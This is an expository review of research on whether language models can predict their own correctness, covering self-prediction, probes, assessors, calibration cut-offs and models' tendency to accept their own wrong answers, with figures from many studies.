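If models can report private information about their abilities, their confidence should help in choosing between them. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* with 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before each model tried to answer a question, they asked it whether it could, yes or no. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics, and scientific programming. The general-knowledge questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, but the models did not see the passages that contain the answers.

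Two models can rank questions in the same order of difficulty and still give different replies if their cut-offs for answering yes differ. If one answers yes to 90% of the questions and the other to 40%, the first will be the one that answers yes whenever they disagree. Moran and Whiting used a statistical method that allows for different cut-offs. On SQuAD, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The shared scale was weaker for academic subjects and law. The method's assumptions failed for mathematics and programming, so its results there are only exploratory.

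A shared confidence scale could be reasonable, since models also tend to succeed on the same questions. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in performance. But the confidence and performance scales matched mainly on questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Their correlation was 0.59 across all questions and fell to 0.23 on those where between 10% and 90% of models succeeded and between 10% and 90% predicted they would.

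To look for knowledge specific to each model, Moran and Whiting measured what they call pairwise calibration. They compared two models on questions that one predicted it could answer and the other predicted it could not, and checked whether the confident model did better. Over many questions, the measure is 1 if the more confident model always does better, 0 if confidence and performance are unrelated, and −1 if the more confident model always does worse.

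The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH (a set of olympiad-level problems), and 0.072 on MATH. These values were statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny, and part of the effect requires no self-knowledge. If a strong model is confident about every question and a weak one about none, the more confident model will usually do better, even though neither has assessed the questions individually. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

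The MATH result had another explanation, which is that models trained to reason at length often solved the problem before saying whether they could solve it. The relation appeared mainly in pairs with one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where its median was 0.129, and was not significant when both models were the same type. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using its ability instead of assessing it. Someone who only wants a reliable forecast may not care about the distinction, but a forecast that requires solving the problem saves little time or money.

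They also compared individual models with the group. For seven combinations of a model and a benchmark, they asked the model the confidence question 20 times and used its share of yes replies as its score. In six of the seven cases, the average of all the models' single replies predicted the model's correctness better than its own score did. For GPT-4o on MATH, the group's AUROC was 0.742 and GPT-4o's own was 0.630. This is weaker evidence against a private signal than the pairwise result, because averaging many models removes noise, so the group can beat a member that has some private information but reports it poorly.

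The pairwise result is also limited, because a yes-or-no reply is the same whether a model is 60% or 99% sure and could easily hide a signal as faint as the one Ashuach and colleagues found. The two studies are compatible if each model's activations contain a little information about its own knowledge that its replies don't convey.

### Information that models do not report

The strongest evidence for such a gap comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones on tasks such as counting objects, reading text and solving visual mathematics problems. Before the test, they showed each model two examples of each task and asked how many of 100 new, similar questions it would answer correctly. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, predicted 80% for spatial relations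 and scored 88%, but predicted 82% for visual mathematics and scored 52%.

Across the open models, these self-predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task in 52% of cases, close to chance. The average accuracy of the other models, which uses no information about the target model, identified it in 94%.

Kim and Moon then removed the effect of difficulty shared across models. For each kind of task, they calculated how far each model's accuracy differed from what the other models' average would suggest, did the same for its predictions, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation would be zero if a model's predictions reflected only what is hard for every model. The average correlation was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so the predictions contained little or no information specific to the model.

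Kim and Moon then had the models answer five questions of each kind, without marking the answers, and averaged the probability each model assigned to its own answers. The correlation rose to 0.26, and other models' answer probabilities did not show the same weaknesses. The confidence models stated in words right after answering reflected little of this information. An outsider who read the five answers might have noticed some of the same weaknesses, so the result is better evidence that models fail to report a signal than that nobody else could find it.

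Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on new kinds of task. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but they identified the harder of two kinds of task only 48% to 68% of the time. A model trained to predict another model's accuracy did just as well.

A model may hold information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, possibly because it represents the two separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* (2026) looked for both in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The direction that predicted the model's accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted its stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. If the stated confidence depends mainly on the confidence direction, information along the accuracy direction may never reach the reply. Moran and Whiting also suggest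 that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models overconfident because it doesn't reward doubt.

A model's written reasoning may contain useful information about its correctness that its reply doesn't reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the reasoning that models wrote before their yes-or-no reply, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe" and "wait". On the legal benchmark, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's correctness with an AUROC of 0.788, while the model's own replies scored 0.474. Features of the question alone gave 0.662, so the reasoning text added substantially to the prediction. The classifier beat the models' own replies on three of the six benchmarks, but unlike the models, it was trained on correctness labels. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) was also trained on correctness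 labels, and it beat stated confidence on every measure, including on a dataset it had not trained on.

The activations may also represent confidence rather than correctness. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before its answer represented its confidence in detail but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for confidence based on token probabilities. After accounting for both kinds of confidence, they found no remaining information about correctness that helped predict when the model would abstain.

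*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a model's correctness with its decision to refuse a question. The model makes the decision itself, so something in its activations must produce it. But correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and a model can answer without representing that relation. This is a reason to expect activations to add little to predictions of correctness based on the prompt. In the paper's tests, they added about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise.

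Lu's correctness probes tracked the models' own verdicts on their answers. Lu also split the activations into a part associated with correctness and a part associated with the verdict. The verdict part transferred between mathematics and film facts for every model, but the correctness part scored below chance in the new subject. A signal can therefore be specific to a model and still reflect only the model's own verdict on its answer.

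### Predicting behaviour is a different task

Some of the best-known evidence for private information comes from experiments in which models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet given, such as the second character of the text they would write after "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

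The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

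In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of self-prediction. Where this changed its replies, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

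Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out what they would write and then identifying the requested feature. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting their own behavior when the task was to predict whether a model would give in to a user's hint or challenge. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

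Later work disputes how much this advantage shows about self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model could predict itself better than another model does simply because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Since every model is most similar to itself, it should predict itself best even without a special mechanism for self-knowledge. In tests reported in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple probe on a numerical representation of the input did as well as the models themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

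A more recent version of the swap experiment found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their reply. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on cases about themselves and about each other. For each model, the other predicted the effect of prompt changes as well as the model itself did.

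The best recent evidence on the other side comes from models' explanations of their own decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain it. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy from the explanation divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 6/20, or 30%.

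To test for private information, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's access to its own written reasoning could explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models wrote no reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. A model can also have this advantage without observing its own reasoning. For example, a model that gives a lot of weight to age may mention age in its explanation for the same reason that it uses age in its decision.

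Even if models have private information about their behaviour, it may be of little use for predicting their correctness. Binder and colleagues also distinguish between predicting behaviour and predicting correctness. A model that can simulate its reply can work out the reply's second character, but whether the reply is true also depends on a fact outside the model. For example, a model that would wrongly answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born can simulate that answer and correctly predict that its second letter will be "h". To predict that the answer will be wrong, it also needs some sign that Obama was not born in Chicago.

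By simulating its own answer, a model can detect that it may be wrong when its probability is spread across several answers, because it could then report the low probability of each. Binder and colleagues propose that models predict whether they know something in this way, and they describe Kadavath and colleagues' evidence on models predicting one another's knowledge as mixed but generally positive. The method fails when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, because a perfect simulation would reproduce the same misplaced confidence.

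## Which predictor holds up on new kinds of questions

A probe or an assessor trained on trivia questions may be poor at predicting whether a model will answer tax law questions correctly. The model's stated confidence needs no training questions, but it may be a poor predictor on every subject.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared all three on the same questions. For each of their six open models, they trained an assessor and a probe on TriviaQA, then tested both on five other question sets without retraining. Three sets covered narrow factual subjects: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won gold in an Olympic event. The fourth was plain arithmetic, such as 531 times 955, and the fifth was GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

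| Test questions | 8B: assessor | 8B: stated confidence | 8B: probe | 70B: assessor | 70B: stated confidence | 70B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.502 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| People | 0.630 | 0.499 | 0.722 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Cities | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Medals | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Arithmetic | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
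| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.534 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

(8B is Llama 3.1 8B and 70B is Llama 3.3 70B.)

For the smaller Llama, the assessor beat the probe on trivia but did worse on all three narrow factual subjects. The other models showed much the same pattern. On people, cities, medals and arithmetic, the probe beat the assessor in 23 of 24 comparisons, all except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. Averaged over the six models, the assessor's AUROC fell from 0.807 on trivia to 0.683 on cities, while the probe's rose from 0.776 to 0.842.

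On arithmetic, the assessor's average was 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The larger Llama's stated confidence did best, at 0.913, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The set mixes addition and subtraction with multiplication, and multiplying two three-digit numbers is obviously harder than adding them. A model could get a high score just by stating less confidence for multiplication.

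No method did well on the word problems in GSM8K, where the highest AUROC for any model was 0.601. The models had to answer immediately, without any working, and got between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems right, so the test is weak evidence about models that reason first. Their activations did contain some useful information, but not along the direction that worked for trivia. A probe trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of held-out cases correctly, compared with about 50% for the probe trained on trivia.

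### What the assessor learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the assessor relied on correlations that hold only for trivia, between a question's wording and the model's success, while the probe detected the model's own competence. Their results support the claim about the assessor better than the one about the probe.

They also trained a more flexible assessor, which used the same text embeddings but combined many decision trees. On trivia, it outperformed both the simple assessor and the probe for all six models. It scored 0.853 for the larger Llama, so the probe's lead in the table depends on which assessor it is compared with. On people, cities, medals and GSM8K, the flexible assessor did worse than the simple one for every model. It had fitted the trivia questions more closely, and that gain did not carry over to other questions. Pacchiardi et al. and Zhu et al. also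 found that assessors transfer poorly to new datasets.

The claim about competence is harder to establish because the probe differs from the assessors in two ways. It uses the target model's activations instead of text embeddings, and it uses a simpler rule, the difference between two averages. The simpler of the two assessors transferred better, so some of the probe's advantage may come from its simplicity. Applying the same rule to the text embeddings would show how much.

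The embeddings are also a weak substitute for an outside observer, because they may poorly represent public information, such as how well known Hungerford is, that another language model's activations might capture. Ashuach and colleagues found that a good peer's activations usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. The three-way comparison therefore cannot show that models have a private signal unless a trivia-trained probe on a peer's activations also does worse on cities than one on the model's own activations. It does show that activations were a better input than these text embeddings for new factual subjects.

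*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests that this advantage depends on the model. It tests probes on three factual sets: PopQA, TriviaQA and a new set that includes obscure facts and events after the models' training. When tested on a set it had not been trained on, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its lead over always predicting the more common outcome. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. Size does not seem to be the reason, since the probe for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as the one for Qwen3-1.7B. One possible reason is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly in tests. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

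### One direction or many

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on different subjects and found that the directions in the activations from their smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular. If models represented correctness in a single way, these directions would have been the same. The main exception was cities and people, whose directions were similar to each other and closer to the one from trivia. Each probe worked reasonably well on its own dataset, so some had probably learned cues specific to that dataset. The trivia direction transferred best overall, likely because trivia covers so many topics that no narrow cue works for all of them.

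In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that training probes on several datasets can make them transfer better to new question sets. They trained the probes to distinguish right from wrong answers given to the models, so the probes checked supplied answers rather than predicting whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several datasets, always leaving out the one used for testing, raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.394 to 0.806. Probes for the much older and smaller GPT-2 models improved little.

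A probe can also rank wrong answers above right ones on new data. The TruthfulQA probes tended to do this on HaluEval, a set of questions with background passages, where they scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. It used a probe for problem difficulty to predict whether a model would still answer correctly after a mathematics problem it had solved was changed. The AUROC was 0.88 on competition problems and 0.35 on MATH. The 0.88 comes from only 34 cases, and the reversal may have occurred because the two sets of problems were changed in different ways.

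Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) report the most negative result in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. They trained classifiers on individual neurons instead of whole activations, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task, including general knowledge, law, finance and moral judgement. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and 0.563 on the others. But each classifier was fitted to only about 1,000 questions per task, with at least 322,000 neurons to select from, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the selected sets of neurons overlapped by less than half on average. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of probe than against the existence of a signal shared between subjects.

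Transfer looks better within mathematics than from trivia to mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that monitors a model while it reasons. After training on GSM8K, the probe did almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on those problems. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but still better than all the baselines.

### How much change a trained predictor can take

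A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways, such as its subject, its style and how its wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed these separately. They trained probes on four open models to judge proposed answers to questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, then measured how much AUROC fell after each change.

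| Change from the training questions | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Same questions rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes or slang | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

The probe's performance fell least when the subject changed within medicine, and a change of exam could reduce it seven times as much. Rewriting some of the Indian questions in the style of the US exam did not show that style explained the drop. A company that tests a probe on new specialties from the same exam could therefore be far too optimistic about how the probe will do on questions from another source.

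Self-assessment based on token probabilities is much less sensitive to these changes because it needs no training of its own. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to rate answers and compared them with the probability that the model had given to its own answer. On their measure, rejecting answers at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on the same dataset, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.26 when trained on just one other question-answering dataset. The answer's own probability scored 0.57 in all three comparisons.

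Only one of the 11 trained methods beat the answer's probability on any unfamiliar short-answer data, and that method uses the probability as one of its inputs. Neither approach was much use for long answers, such as summaries, where most probes and the answer's probability scored close to zero outside the probes' training data.

Stacey and colleagues also found that choices that barely matter on familiar questions can matter a lot on new ones. For example, probes on the last layer transferred much worse than those on a middle layer. Some of the drop in score came from how the researchers graded answers. When a language model graded the test answers, the middle-layer probe kept 71% of its original score after training on different tasks, compared with 56% under automatic scoring.

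Results for programming are similar. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared how well a probe and a form of P(True) predict whether a program will pass its tests. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote the programs in Python, C++ and Java.

| Model and predictor | Same language as training | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
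| Qwen3-Coder: P(True) | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss: probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss: P(True) | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The probe had a large lead in the language it was trained on. In a new language, its lead was no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-Coder and had disappeared for gpt-oss.

Much of what transferred was the ability to recognise hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared passing and failing programs written for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64, while the AUROCs for all programs together ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. These predictors could help decide which problems need testing, but they would be poor at choosing the best of several programs for the same problem.

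These three studies tested predictors that have access to the model's answer, and token probabilities are a strong alternative to a probe in that setting. Before the model answers, the alternative is often its stated confidence, which did much worse than a probe in the comparison by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. A probe with broad training data is therefore most useful for predicting success from the question alone.

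### Good rankings with the wrong cut-off

Because AUROC ignores calibration, a probe can seem to transfer well and still need a new cut-off.

The trivia probes ranked answers well on cities, but cut-offs chosen on trivia did not work there. Ministral 8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on cities, but when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the trivia cut-off to predict success or failure, only 50.0% of the predictions were right, no better than chance. A probe trained on cities, with its own cut-off, got 77.4% right. Qwen 2.5 7B's trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.842 on cities but got only 51.5% right. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues moved from exam questions to trivia had the same weakness.

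Using any of these predictors, including stated confidence, on a new subject therefore requires correctness labels from that subject, even if the ranking transfers perfectly.

### When the target model is replaced

A new model creates a similar problem even if the questions stay the same. The predictors differ in how much work they need.

| Predictor | What can be kept | What the new model requires |
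|---|---|---|
| Untrained stated confidence or P(True) | The prompt | A check of calibration and the cut-off |
| P(IK) | The questions | New labels and retraining |
| Probe | The questions | New labels, activations and weights |
| Assessor | The questions, their embeddings and old models' labels | New labels and refitting |

New correctness labels are easy to get only if the questions come with an answer key. The text of a new model's answers may also be useful. *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) profiles 260 open models using both which questions they got right and the text of their answers.

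A probe needs few labels once the layer is chosen. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 labels were enough, but they had already used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer. Probes on larger models needed fewer labels, and probes for arithmetic needed the most. On GSM8K, the trivia probe stayed near chance no matter how many trivia labels it was trained on.

Checking a cut-off can take more labels than training a probe. To confirm that about 5% of accepted answers are wrong, within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, a company needs to grade about 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 accepted answers. Self-assessment needs this check too, so it saves less labelling than it first appears to.

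Reusing an old probe on another model would avoid collecting new training labels, but the probe's weights don't work there because each model arranges information differently in its activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, but ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance.

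They solve this by describing each problem by its similarity to a fixed set of other problems, called anchors. They run 300 anchors through both models and record the activations from every layer. For a new problem with activations u and an anchor with activations v, they compute the angle arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)), which is small when the model represents the two problems similarly. Each problem then has 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If a new problem is close to the same anchors in both models, a probe trained on one model's angles can work on the other's. Using the probe on a new model requires running the anchors through that model, but not grading its answers.

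Bakker and Louizos used this method to predict whether models with 4 to 12 billion parameters would solve MATH problems, based on their activations during the first 128 tokens of each solution. A probe trained and tested on the same model had an AUROC of 0.818. A probe carried over from another model had an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as an ordinary probe trained on the target model's own labels (0.779). The method also outperformed an ordinary probe when the model stayed the same but the problems changed from MATH to GSM8K (0.753 compared with 0.630). When both the model and the problems changed, its AUROC was 0.705.

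The paper reports that carried-over probes keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average, but that average includes tasks other than predicting the model's own correctness. On trivia, for example, the probe predicted which option was correct, not whether the model would choose it. The MATH result is the relevant one here, and it can be explained without a private signal. If the probe mostly detects how hard a problem is, it should work on any model that represents difficulty in a similar way.

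The method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a family that the researchers had left out when they trained and chose the probes. On MATH problems, the probe carried over from other models had an AUROC of 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own labels reached about 0.785, so the activations did contain information about correctness that the old probe could not use. The old probe had worked on all the models used to select it, so a company switching to GPT-OSS-20B could not have predicted the failure from those results and would have needed correctness labels from the new model to detect it.

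## Whether a model's confidence fails where its answers fail

Self-assessment can fail on familiar questions as well as new ones. For example, if a model has learned something false about a drug, the falsehood may cause both a wrong answer and high confidence in that answer.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be confident in many of its wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 900 answers with 95% confidence, 855 of them right, and 100 answers with 40% confidence, 40 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a system that accepts every answer above 90% confidence will accept 45 of the model's 105 wrong answers. If most of those 45 are about one group of drugs, a doctor who often asks about those drugs will see confident errors far more often than the average rate of 5%.

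The most direct measure of this danger is the false acceptance rate, P(accept | wrong), the share of wrong answers that a predictor accepts. In the example, the predictor accepts 45 of 105 wrong answers (43%) and 96% of right answers. Because the model is usually right, only 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a harder subject where half the model's answers were wrong, the same acceptance rates would make 31% of the accepted answers wrong.

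### How often models accept their own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptance in six small open models that take both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets. In a fresh conversation, the same model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Another language model labeled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. A human expert checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 98.

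The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, from 46% for Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The reported averages imply that they accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

A model might accept its own mistakes simply because it accepts nearly everything. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, which the six had produced, without revealing which model wrote each one. They used a regression to control for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. All six models still showed own-error dependence, with odds of accepting a wrong answer between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was their own.

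The odds of accepting an error are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of accepting it. If a model accepts other models' errors half the time, those odds are 1. Its odds of accepting its own errors would then be 2.32 at the low end of the range and 8.53 at the high end, so it would accept between 70% (2.32/3.32) and 90% (8.53/9.53) of them.

Part of this effect is that models prefer their own answers, whether right or wrong. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The preference was therefore 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers. This difference was statistically significant on average but varied widely, from +26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4.

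The preference for right answers does not show that the models favour their own style, however. A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again would also favour its own answers, right or wrong, because it would tend to reach the same result twice. Jin and colleagues found that when a model solved a problem again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a separate check of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of second attempts were right. Hiding the first answer therefore does not make the second attempt an independent check.

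Seeing a proposed answer can also make a model agree with it. The researchers took 68 questions on which Phi-4 had accepted a proposed "yes" or "no" and showed it the opposite answer. It accepted that answer too on 63 of them.

These errors can persist when a system uses the model's verdicts as feedback. Over five rounds of answering and checking, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. The models corrected no more than 6% of them.

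### A repair that uses the same model

Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptance without using another model. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks only the answers the model has accepted. The model solves the problem again, without being shown its original answer, to produce an alternative answer. It then writes a neutral question that would decide between the two. If the answers were "left lung" and "right lung", for example, the question might ask which lung contains the shadow. In a fresh conversation, the model is given the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes. It then matches the observation to one of the two answers without being told which was the original. The system keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

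MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from 71.0% to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. But the reported averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 81% to 62%. The gap between the two rates roughly doubled, so MirageCheck did more than make the models stricter. Even so, they still accepted about two in five wrong answers and rejected a similar share of right ones.

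MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per question on the two datasets where the researchers counted them. The extra calls alone do not explain the improvement, because on two datasets a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. Asking a narrow question about the image seems to help because the model can sometimes answer it correctly even when it gets the full problem wrong.

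Medical images may be an unusually hard case, because false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images in a smaller comparison. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to larger models or other subjects, but the method for separating own-error dependence from leniency would work for any group of models.

### Whether the answer appears to be the model's own

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who seems to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and presented each of the four options as the proposed answer. They placed the same answer once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and once in the user's turn.

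All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average increase was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for a written percentage and 0.268 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". The increase varied greatly between models. For a written percentage, it was 0.015 for the largest Llama model and 0.354 for the larger Qwen model.

An easy remedy for this bias is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. Doing so lowered calibration error by 0.098 on average for P(True) and by 0.261 for the verbal scale. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration, which can improve without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

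The bias also cannot explain the dependence on the model's own errors in the medical study, because every proposed answer there appeared in the user's message. A model can therefore favour its own mistakes both because of where they appear and because of what it has learned, and moving the answer removes only the first cause.

### When nothing in the output gives a warning

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on many people's devices and that Apple lets developers build into their apps. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it predicted correctness slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.47. About 68% of its answers were wrong and highly confident. Stated confidence was no more useful in three other small models, from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families,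 which had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

The Apple model did worst on questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. It confidently made up an answer to 69% of 110 such questions, compared with 7% to 26% for the other models.

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether users could spot the errors from visible features of the answers. They measured 15 such features, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence, in 3,019 highly confident answers. A classifier trained on these features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. The features did not include the subject of the question, so an assessor might still have predicted some of these failures.

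Self-consistency did much better. The system sampled five answers to each question and abstained when they disagreed too much. On 103 trivia questions, accuracy among the accepted answers rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but coverage fell to 28.2%. The system accepted 29 answers, and five were wrong.

Sampling several answers does not help detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that detection methods based only on the answering model perform poorly on these self-consistent errors.

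### Errors that a model can detect

If a model's confidence came only from the process that chose its answer, the model could never detect its own mistakes. A model that always picks its most probable answer gives that answer a higher probability than the alternatives, even when it is wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests whether models also make a partly separate judgement after completing an answer. People do something similar when they cannot recall a name but can recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

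Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, then judged whether each of its answers was right. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. That false acceptance rate is close to the 71.0% for medical images, but Gemma was a much better judge of its own answers than the medical models were, because it accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones.

The researchers then tried to predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject when asked to check them. The probabilities of the answer's tokens did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.481, and combining them with other outputs such as stated confidence gave 0.715. A probe on the activations just after the answer reached 0.958. Gemma had not yet received the request to check its answer, so its activations already contained information about whether it would reject the answer, and its stated confidence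 conveyed only part of that information.

This is good evidence that a model's confidence does not always fail where its answers do. But the probe predicted which errors Gemma would reject, not which answers were wrong, and it helps little with the errors that Gemma accepted. A system that abstained whenever Gemma rejected its own answer would lower the error rate from 24.5% to about 18%.

Detecting a mistake was also easier than fixing it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

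Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than at rejecting its own. This fits the idea that a model's confidence fails where its answers fail, though the comparison may be uneven. A model usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, whereas a researcher can supply a wrong answer to a question the model would have got right.

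### Whether a second model is an independent check

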